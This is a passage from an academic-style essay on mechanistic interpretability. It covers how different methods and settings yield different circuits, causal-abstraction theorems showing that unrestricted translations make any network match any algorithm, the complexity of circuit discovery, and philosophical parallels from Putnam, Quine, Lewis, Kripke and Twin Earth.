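Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the same model and two-name task but varied the method of analysis. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether competent analysts using different settings would file compatible accounts. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

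A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Much of this variation comes from the size of the circuits, which depends on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the layers named in their statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but an analyst's settings strongly influence what gets reported.

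Mahale also disputes Bayat Makou and colleagues' claim that the circuits are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, barely more than their accuracy would produce by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than chance. Two circuits that give random answers will agree only by chance, whatever mechanism the model uses. For the most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, the low kappa means only that their few mistakes fell on different examples.

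The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits from one method, nearly all of which recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale compared circuits produced by a range of defensible settings, including many circuits that can't do the task. Mahale's result is a strong reason not to rely on a single analysis, but weak evidence that the model itself contains conflicting mechanisms.

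Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small models on questions that take two steps to answer. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, for instance, a model has to get from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 units and gave them the activations they have when the question is only who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here "Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random units never did. Because a group of 12 units has only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz was able to test all of them.

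In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. (Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.) The units' effects mostly add together, and a smaller total effect is enough to change the answer when the model is less confident. The subsets are therefore more like different combinations of units that add up to a large enough effect than like rival algorithms.

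### Stricter standards

A group of units can also pass the usual tests without explaining much. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a model for the capitals of countries and found 12 units that seemed important. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect either. The preference depended on these units being active, but there was no sign that they held information about the particular country. Comparing the two interventions is an easy way to catch this mistake.

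Méloux and colleagues suggest more generally that an explanation should account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes. They also recommend checking explanations against several standards instead of trying to get a perfect score on one.

Adding or replacing a few examples can change which circuit a search finds. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by running the search 1,000 times, each time after deleting a random selection of the examples, and keeping only the components that the searches consistently include. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, a limited number of changes to the examples would not alter the decision about any of these components. The limit is one added, removed or replaced example under their standard settings for images, but it can reach 59 with larger sets of examples.

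On the two-name task in GPT-2, the certified circuit is as accurate as the ordinary one and has 58% fewer connections. In an image-recognition network, certified circuits for individual classes, such as crocodiles, had about half as many units as ordinary circuits and averaged 95% accuracy instead of 83%. The higher accuracy is hard to interpret because the team tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100% on the crocodiles.

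The guarantee also applies to one search method at a time. If another method consistently favours different components, it could produce a different circuit with an equally good certificate.

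## Proofs about how far full access can fix an interpretation

The number of explanations that fit a small network depends on what kinds of explanation researchers allow. Philosophers had already argued that without limits on how computations map onto physical systems, nearly every system performs every computation. In 2025 a team proved a similar result for neural networks, which holds even if researchers can carry out every possible interchange intervention.

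### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object exposed to its surroundings, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. John Searle later similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Shagrir explains that such claims threaten the idea that having a mind means implementing the right computation, because a rock and a person would implement the same computations.

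Putnam's argument depends on how we label the rock's states. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its temperature and the forces on it keep changing. If its states in four successive minutes are p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>4</sub>, then defining A as "p<sub>1</sub> or p<sub>3</sub>" and B as "p<sub>2</sub> or p<sub>4</sub>" makes the rock match a machine that alternates between states A and B. Other definitions make the same rock match a machine that counts.

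| Minute | Rock | Alternating machine | Counting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p<sub>1</sub> | A | 0 |
| 2 | p<sub>2</sub> | B | 1 |
| 3 | p<sub>3</sub> | A | 2 |
| 4 | p<sub>4</sub> | B | 3 |

A longer program only needs a longer list.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that this isn't enough for implementation. Nothing connects p<sub>1</sub> with p<sub>3</sub> except the list. The list also covers only what the rock actually did, whereas the machine's rule determines what would follow A whenever and however the machine reached it. If the rock had been slightly warmer in the first minute, it would have been in a state not on the list.

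Chalmers saw that a requirement about what the system would have done in other circumstances is still too weak by itself. A rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for any automaton that takes no input, because the clock runs through new states whatever else happens and each dial setting can stand for a different starting state. He therefore added a requirement about the system's parts, which is very hard for a rock to meet. The state of a computation has several components, each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect each other as the computation specifies.

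*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. It argues that, over a limited period, the states of any open system can be matched to those an automaton goes through as it runs one program on one input. This could matter if experience depends only on what actually happens in a system. But an explanation of a network should also cover what it would do with other inputs, which someone with full access can check.

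### A formal test for a match

The theory of causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the candidate algorithm as causal models, meaning lists of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules. To compare the two models, a researcher needs a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω that does the same for interventions. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, and Run for the values that all the variables take when a model runs. The two match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

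τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the same-or-different test on two pairs of objects, which is called hierarchical equality. The obvious algorithm takes two steps:

S<sub>1</sub> = 1 if the first two objects are the same, otherwise 0

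S<sub>2</sub> = 1 if the last two objects are the same, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if S<sub>1</sub> = S<sub>2</sub>, otherwise 0

They also built a small network by hand that matches this algorithm. If each object is coded as 0 or 1, its first layer calculates

h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>), h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>)

h<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>4</sub>), h<sub>4</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>4</sub> − x<sub>3</sub>)

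When the first two objects are the same, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are both 0, and otherwise exactly one of them is 1. So τ can compute S<sub>1</sub> by checking whether h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are equal, and S<sub>2</sub> by checking the other pair. For the objects 1, 1, 0, 1, S<sub>1</sub> is 1, S<sub>2</sub> is 0, and the answer is 0. If a researcher sets h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> to the values they have when the first two objects are 0 and 1, S<sub>1</sub> becomes 0, and the algorithm correctly predicts that the network's answer will change to 1.

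In this network each variable has its own units, but this is rare in trained networks. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task in the usual way, they found no sets of units that matched S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub>, and found a match only after rotating the activations. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and a rotation describes the same point with different axes. With two units, for example, the new axes could follow the sum and the difference of their activations. An interchange intervention then swaps the coordinate on one new axis and converts the result back into ordinary activations. A program called distributed alignment search adjusts the rotation until these swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network had learned essentially the algorithm that psychologists had proposed for people.

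### Stranger redescriptions

The formal test also permits redescriptions much stranger than a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two intermediate variables. D<sub>1</sub> records whether the objects in the first pair match, and D<sub>2</sub> is the final answer, calculated from all four objects in one step. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out, because the second pair matches exactly when D<sub>1</sub> equals D<sub>2</sub>. Describing the circuit by D<sub>1</sub> and "whether D<sub>1</sub> equals D<sub>2</sub>" therefore loses no information, and these are the two variables of the two-step algorithm.

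The interventions are more awkward because setting S<sub>1</sub> to "same" means fixing D<sub>1</sub> at 1 and also rewiring D<sub>2</sub> so that it depends only on the second pair. The circuit then behaves exactly as the two-step algorithm predicts, but many people would still say it uses a different method.

The equation alone can't settle this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match can be combined with a reversible translation, so an algorithm that matches a network also matches any reversible rewriting of it. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a set of permitted translations. Someone has to decide whether that set contains only rotations, all reversible functions, or something in between.

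### A theorem about unrestricted translations

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if every reversible translation of a layer's activations is permitted. Any network that performs a task then matches every algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of all possible texts.
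2. Two different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. From every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough for each variable in the algorithm to have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

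Most of these conditions are reasonable for language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second condition. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activations. The third condition can fail if a model's last layer is too narrow to make every word its top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

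The proof constructs a translation one layer at a time. The inputs can be numbered, so the activation patterns produced by them and any earlier swaps can be numbered too. There are more real numbers than any numbered list can contain, so the translation can give each pattern new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole pattern on its own. The translation assigns one coordinate to S<sub>1</sub>. To find the value of S<sub>1</sub>, a researcher looks up which pattern the coordinate belongs to and what the algorithm would calculate in that case.

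If nobody intervenes, translating the activations and translating them back changes nothing, so the network gives its usual right answer. Suppose a researcher takes the coordinate for S<sub>1</sub> from input 17 and leaves the others as they were for input 42. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the translation can be defined to turn it back into whichever activations the proof needs. These are activations that lead the rest of the network to the answer the algorithm would give with S<sub>1</sub> from input 17 and everything else from input 42. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Tiny changes to them leave the answer the same, so there are enough suitable patterns to give every mixture a different one, which keeps the translation reversible.

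In effect, the translation contains a list of the algorithm's answers, much as Putnam's mapping contained a list of the rock's states. But it also covers what would happen after every swap, and each variable has its own coordinate, so the construction seems to satisfy Chalmers's demands if such a coordinate counts as a part. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

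The theorem does not apply if only rotations are permitted, because a rotation can't be adjusted separately for each mixture. It also relies on numbers with unlimited precision. A computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so one coordinate can distinguish only a limited number of patterns. Experiments are needed to show whether usable translations of this kind exist in practice.

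### High scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues began with the hierarchical equality task. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units, each object was a list of four numbers, and the trained network was right more than 99% of the time. They compared three kinds of alignment map: single units, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can represent much more complicated translations. They measured each map's interchange-intervention accuracy on examples it had not been trained on.

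Single units generally did worst. With rotations, the two-step algorithm matched the first two layers much better than the third, which would usually count as evidence about where the network keeps the two judgements. But when the map was a ten-layer reversible network, scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network.

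For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object and does all the comparing at the end, every kind of map stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a training procedure can find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. A map trained on 1.28 million never got above 55%, even on its training examples. They think the map was too small to represent such a complicated function. Geiger and colleagues write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the translations, which is true of this algorithm but not of the others.

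The team then tested Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training, on the two-name task that other teams had studied in GPT-2. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger of the four model sizes tested (160 million and 410 million weights) learned the task, but reversible networks matched the algorithm perfectly to the untrained versions of all four.

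This result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because these scores count only runs with a swap. Without a swap, the map has no effect and the untrained model still can't do the task. An untrained model also violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the result does not follow from the theorem.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Because of this, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify the intuition formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher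 than the model itself, so they too may have partly learned the task.

A stricter test separated the trained and untrained models. The main experiment tested the maps on new sentences that reused the same names. When the team tested with different names, they could no longer match the untrained model to the algorithm, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the reversible network still gave a perfect match and the rotation a fairly good one. The map for the untrained model had presumably memorised something about particular names.

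### Does prediction leave only one explanation?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence and keep their permissive definition of implementation. If a translation lets someone completely control a network in an algorithm's terms, they would say the network implements the algorithm, however contrived the translation is. They suggest reading the proof as a method for gaining such control. But they say that some true claims of this kind explain little.

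Their reason is that people usually want to know how a system will handle inputs that nobody has tried, and what it will do after further learning, rather than to explain a fixed set of its behaviours at one moment. Many tasks also have no exact boundary. If a child passes the hierarchical equality test with shapes and faces by using the two-step algorithm, she should also pass with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A translation that only lists known cases gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how well language models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

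As the test with new names shows, this requirement can eliminate bad candidates, but it doesn't guarantee that only one will remain. The XOR unit can still be described as either AND or a carry, because there are no more inputs to try. Méloux and colleagues' counts suggest that such ties may be common in small networks.

Further training can distinguish some networks that match the same algorithm. Suppose researchers retrain two networks to report only whether the second pair of objects is the same. One of them already has a part that records this. The other is like the circuit with D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub>, and still has to learn to compare the two. The first network would probably learn faster, although both matched the two-step algorithm under the permissive definition. This is a good reason to describe them differently, but the prediction also depends on the training method and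 the new task, which aren't part of either original network.

We can therefore rank the candidate interpretations by how well they predict, and the ranking can depend on what we want to predict. Geiger and colleagues seem comfortable with this. They hold that good explanations suit the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them, and they expect the right limits on translations to differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

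Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view. They argue that a network's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation, the "ur-explanation", in terms of its learned internal structure. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the real ones. They also think good explanations compress what they explain, which counts against a translation that has to list every case. These standards are useful but don't distinguish between the two descriptions of the XOR unit, which predict exactly the same activations. At most, they would identify a unique mechanism without settling what its states mean, a problem that philosophers also raise about human language.

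### Limits on the translation

Another response is to restrict the translations in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that there can be several alignment maps even between one network and one algorithm. Its definition of a representation adds requirements, including linear maps of limited size, so that every layer's representation identifies what the network will output.

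Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a linear map can find a "parasite" feature, which links causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. The risk increases with more flexible maps. In one test, such a map made it look as though the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Parasite features resemble the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found, and because linear maps can find them too, banning complicated maps would not be enough to prevent misleading interpretations.

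Maps that are too simple can miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and its position in the sequence in the pattern's size, and no linear map can separate the two properly. They knew of no clear case of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, though some features, such as the days of the week, need more than one dimension. *Parasite Features* warns that finding a parasite does not show that the real variable is absent, and recommends harder test tasks and more flexible maps when simple ones fail. Researchers therefore have to balance the risk of inventing a variable against the risk of missing one, and the theorem gives no rule for doing so.

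### Questions that take too long to answer

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as an explanation, finding one might take too long. There are a huge number of possible circuits, but a clever method might not have to check most of them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated which questions about circuits can be answered with such shortcuts. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist of plain layers of units and are a component of transformers.

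They count a question as tractable if some method always answers it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Many questions about circuits are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows such a method and most experts believe none exists.

For example, one problem is to find a circuit within a given size limit, such as 50 units, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. This is NP-hard in general, and it remains hard when the network is shallow. For many problems of this kind, Adolfi and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the best one, or even be right with high probability, under the standard assumptions of complexity theory.

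The difficulty also depends on how many inputs the circuit has to cover. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once. Checking directly that it agrees with the network on every possible input may take an enormous number of runs, since just 50 on/off inputs have more than a million billion combinations. Some questions about circuits belong to a class that experts believe is even harder than the NP problems. Adolfi and colleagues proved that questions about known inputs and questions about all inputs can differ in difficulty, and they think this helps explain why some circuits look right on the tested examples but fail elsewhere.

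Less ambitious questions can be tractable. Adolfi and colleagues recommend looking for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit known to be essential, though others may be superfluous. To find one in a network of 300 units, a researcher can put the units in any order and remove them from the front. The whole network produces the behaviour and an empty one presumably doesn't, so at some point removing one more unit breaks it. The researcher starts by removing half the units, then removes more if the behaviour persists or restores some if it doesn't, halving the range each time. After at most nine tests, the researcher has a working circuit and knows one unit whose removal breaks it, though a different order might produce a different circuit.

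It is also easy to find which units respond most strongly to a concept, given a list of examples, because this takes only one run per example. But this kind of selectivity misled researchers about the microprocessor, so the answer to an easy question may not explain anything.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, about understanding minds through their circuits. They proved that the task remains hard, even to do approximately, after many of the practical obstacles researchers face are removed. This qualifies the thought experiment about unlimited access to a brain, because perfect recordings and interventions would not make every question about circuits answerable in a reasonable time.

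These are worst-case results, so no efficient method works for every network. Such proofs usually turn a known hard problem into a question about a specially constructed network. Trained networks may be easier to interpret, as the ones that learned modular addition were. Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about typical networks to assume they are easier than the worst case. They add that current search methods often disagree or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. This may be because the problems are hard in practice or because the methods are poor.

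The results also don't rule out success by other methods. A researcher with a good hypothesis may propose the right circuit without a long search, and can then check it quickly on any particular input. Hardness is also a separate problem from underdetermination. The smallest circuit that reproduces a given output has a definite size, even if nobody can calculate it. A circuit that takes nine tests to find may be one of thousands that work equally well.

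## Thought experiments in which every physical fact is known

The proofs that good circuits are hard to find don't limit an observer with unlimited time. Philosophers have often imagined such observers, who know every physical fact about a person, and asked what they could still be unsure of. They might be unsure because physical knowledge doesn't reveal some fact, or because there is no fact to reveal. Nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died, but there was a definite number. Someone who knew the number might still be unable to say whether he was bald, because there is no exact number of hairs below which a man counts as bald.

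### Quine's rabbit

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, and anyone who points at one points at the other. The linguist could point to the ears and then the tail and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit", but the linguist also has to translate the word for "same". If it means "belongs to the same animal as", the "yes" fits "rabbit part" equally well, because the change in one translation makes up for the change in the other.

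Quine complained in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970) that this example had "figured too centrally" in discussions of his view. His main argument starts from physics, where two theories might fit every possible observation and still disagree about what exists. Quine usually held that one of them could still be right. He argued that even after we had settled the physics, two translation manuals could disagree with each other and both fit the whole truth about nature, including every speaker's brain and everything each speaker would say in any situation. He concluded that neither manual is the right one, and called this indeterminacy to distinguish it from a mere shortage of evidence.

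The argument needs two premises. The first is that rival manuals fit all the physical facts, and the second is that nothing else could make one of them correct. Anyone who thinks the world is entirely physical will find the second hard to reject, so most critics dispute the first. They add conditions that a correct translation must meet, such as simplicity, which favours "rabbit" over "attached rabbit part". Quine agreed that linguists should prefer the simpler manual, but thought this was only a matter of convenience.

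A similar question comes up with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the common assumption among researchers that there is one true set of features still to be found. They recommend judging each way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, which may vary with the purpose.

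### Solving for Karl

Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's ideas, pointed out that an interpreter has to work out at the same time what people believe and what their words mean. If someone under a clear sky utters a sentence that seems to mean "it's raining", either the speaker has a false belief or the interpreter has mistranslated the sentence. Davidson proposed a principle of charity, which says that the interpreter should choose meanings that make most of the speaker's beliefs true, as far as the interpreter can judge.

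Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives his interpreter far more data. We know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including every particle in him, his whole physical history, and what would have happened if things had been different. We know nothing yet about his beliefs, desires or language. Lewis isn't interested in how anyone would find these out. He asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", and the all-knowing interpreter is only a way to dramatise the question. He proposes six principles that a correct interpretation has to satisfy, at least approximately:

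1. Charity: Karl believes and wants what we would in his place, allowing for his history of evidence and training.
2. Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons to move as he does.
3. Truthfulness: he follows a convention of speaking truly. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and thinks that others do too.
4. Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
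5. Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes.
6. The triangle principle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis's answer to Quine depends on his view that these principles are common-sense platitudes that jointly define belief, desire and meaning. If he is right, fitting the principles makes an interpretation true, so an interpretation that makes Karl a reasonable person with a simple grammar is more than convenient. Someone who regards charity as merely the interpreter's habit will not accept that definition.

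The choice of data also matters. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences Karl accepts. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes from all his behaviour and then use them to interpret his language. He suspected that Davidson's problem on its own might have many solutions, even if the full problem had a nearly unique solution.

Lewis admits that some indeterminacy remains. He concedes to Quine that the meanings of whole sentences don't fix the meanings of their parts. Sometimes no interpretation fits all the principles, as with a compulsive thief whose desires are confused, and there may be several equally good compromises. But he refuses to accept that two conflicting interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that the list of principles was incomplete. He calls this a credo, and it protects his view from any possible counterexample.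 Researchers are in a similar position if they respond to the proof that any network matches any algorithm by adding restrictions until only one match is left.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, holds that if the best interpretations tie, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, adds that this does not threaten materialism, since an exact physical copy of Karl would be indeterminate in the same respects. Davidson was less worried about rival interpretations, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers to record the same temperatures.

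### Perverse interpretations that fit all behaviour

Lewis later showed why it isn't enough for an interpretation to make sense of what Karl does. Suppose A and B are two ways the world might be, and Karl would see and do exactly the same things in both. The only difference is that in B, terrible things happen wherever he can't see them. An interpretation specifies how probable Karl thinks each world is and how much he would like it. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

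| | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| World A | probability 9%, value 10 | probability 1%, value −50 |
| World B | probability 1%, value −50 | probability 9%, value 10 |
| Together | probability 10%, average value 4 | probability 10%, average value 4 |

The perverse Karl thinks hidden horrors are likely and is pleased about it. Since he acts the same way in A and B, only the combined figures affect which action seems best to him. These figures are the same in both interpretations, so nothing he could ever do would favour one interpretation over the other.

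Charity rules out the perverse interpretation because we wouldn't have such beliefs and desires in Karl's place. Lewis came to think that charity itself relies on a distinction between more and less natural properties. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, being negatively charged is far more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis takes this difference to be an objective feature of the world. Other things being equal, the correct interpretation gives Karl thoughts about fairly natural properties. On that interpretation, for instance, he wants a long life, rather than a long life unless he was born on a Monday and, in that case, a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

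However, it can be difficult to judge how natural something is. The networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a jumble of frequencies until someone described the numbers by their exponents. Lewis accepted that naturalness comes in degrees, and he had no precise way of weighing it against the other principles.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke presented the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1982, as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. You now add 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus, which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and otherwise gives 5.

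| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All your past answers fit both functions. If you meant quus, the answer that agrees with your past meaning is 5. The sceptic doesn't believe that you meant quus, but asks which fact about you makes it false that you did.

The sceptic accepts any kind of fact, mental or physical, that passes two tests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the fact must make it true that you meant plus and must determine how you ought to answer now. Your past calculations fail because there are only finitely many of them. Remembering a rule such as "count the two heaps together" doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

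The most promising candidate is your disposition to answer 125, but you have no disposition to give the sum of numbers so long that you would die before you finished reading them. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers, but if dispositions fixed the meaning of "plus", those answers would be right by definition. We can set the mistakes aside only if we already know which function the person meant.

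Kripke wrote that even God, looking into your mind, could not find there that you meant addition. On the standard reading, the sceptic therefore claims that there is no fact about what you meant, rather than that you can't be certain of it. Hannah Ginsborg has argued that the sceptic's argument also depends on a claim about knowledge, while *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* defends the standard reading.

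Kripke, in a response he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact that makes someone mean plus rather than quus. On this view, we may say that people mean plus if their answers agree with ours often enough. Lewis replies that people mean addition by default. Quus is less natural because it treats large numbers differently from small ones, so someone means quus only if there is a particular reason to interpret them that way, such as their having decided to tease philosophers. This is probably the strongest reply for anyone who wants to defend facts about meaning. But it works only if naturalness helps determine what people mean, and the sceptic will ask what makes that true.

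### Twin Earth

In 1975, Hilary Putnam asked whether what is inside a person's head fixes what the person's words refer to. He imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone could analyse either liquid, a man on Earth has an exact double there (ignoring the water in their bodies). Both say "water" in the same situations and have the same inner states. Putnam concluded that the man on Earth refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and his double to XYZ, so inner states alone don't fix reference.

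The argument relies on the judgement that the two words already referred to different liquids in 1750. Most philosophers came to accept this judgement, but many add that the doubles also have something mental in common. In a similar case from Lewis, Pierre has heard of a pretty city called "Londres", which is in fact London. He could have been just the same psychologically if he had heard the name from people talking about Bristol. We would then ordinarily say he believed that Bristol was pretty, but the belief that guides his behaviour, which Lewis calls belief in the narrow psychological sense, would have been the same.

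In the Twin Earth thought experiment, the physical facts settle what "water" refers to, since an observer who knows what is in the rivers knows the answer. The argument limits what we can learn from inner states alone, including the weights and activations of a network.

Lewis's postscripts give another reason to look beyond a single system. He imagines a faulty pocket calculator of a mass-produced type. In calculators of this type, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. In the faulty one, the state has different causes and effects, so nobody who studied that calculator alone would interpret the state that way. Lewis thinks the state still has that meaning, because it does in calculators of this type. If he is right, what a damaged network represents could depend on its undamaged copies.

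### Content from selection and learning

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others developed theories in which what a state represents depends on its history. A frog's visual cells respond to both flies and small black pellets, and the frog snaps its tongue at both. On one version of the theory, snapping at a pellet is a mistake because the cells represent flies or food, and they represent this because it is what they helped the frog's ancestors to catch. Dretske gave learning a similar role. A state comes to represent something if the animal learned to let that state control its behaviour because the state indicated that thing.

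These theories explain how a state can be wrong, which is hard to do with present causes and effects alone. But a state's history can fit more than one account of what it represents. If nearly every small dark moving thing in the frog's past was a fly, then responding to flies and responding to small dark moving things brought the same benefits.

In Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987), lightning hits a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson, which walks home and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that the copy would have no thoughts and its words would mean nothing, because it had never learned any words. Many people find this hard to believe of something that talks and acts just as he did. Philosophers who think that having thoughts depends on having the right history usually reply that real minds have histories, and that a theory of real minds needn't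 cover such an accident.

### What a record of training would add

A network's developer can, in principle, record every training example, in order, with its effect on each weight, which is everything Dretske would want to know. Williams and colleagues ask whether the content of a vector (a list of activations) depends on its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states. They call the vector the vehicle and distinguish it from what it represents. Full access to a network reveals the vehicles, but a record of training helps identify what they represent only if history is relevant to content.

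A training record would help an interpreter apply the principle of charity. Suppose a model gives the wrong name for a country's prime minister. If its training texts all date from before an election, the interpreter can treat this as a mistake that anyone with the same evidence would make. If the texts repeatedly gave the new name, the interpreter should look for another explanation, such as role play or a fault in recall. Lewis included Karl's history of evidence and training among the physical facts, so an interpreter who has only a model's weights has less information than Lewis's interpreter had.

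A record of training could also settle whether the unit in the XOR network means "both inputs are 1" or "there is a 1 to carry". If someone had cut the network out of a larger one that learned to add long numbers, a historical theory would support the second description. But if the network had learned XOR as a separate network, from the four possible inputs, the record would support neither description over the other.

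Twin Earth shows that the record has to include more than the training texts. Books written on the two planets before 1750 could match letter for letter, and models trained on them could end up with identical weights. To find out which liquid a model's word "water" refers to, if it refers to anything, we would need to know where the texts came from and which liquid their writers called "water".

The record does little to answer Quine, because anyone who can reinterpret a model's sentences about rabbits as sentences about rabbit parts can do the same to every sentence in its training data. It doesn't fully answer Kripke either. Suppose a network learned to add from examples that used only numbers below 57. Full access shows what it outputs for 68 and 57, but the examples don't show whether that output is correct, since they fit plus and quus equally well. The programmer's code for generating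 the examples may contain a plus sign, but the sceptic will ask what the programmer meant by it. Kripke similarly argues that a calculator malfunctions only relative to what its designer intended.

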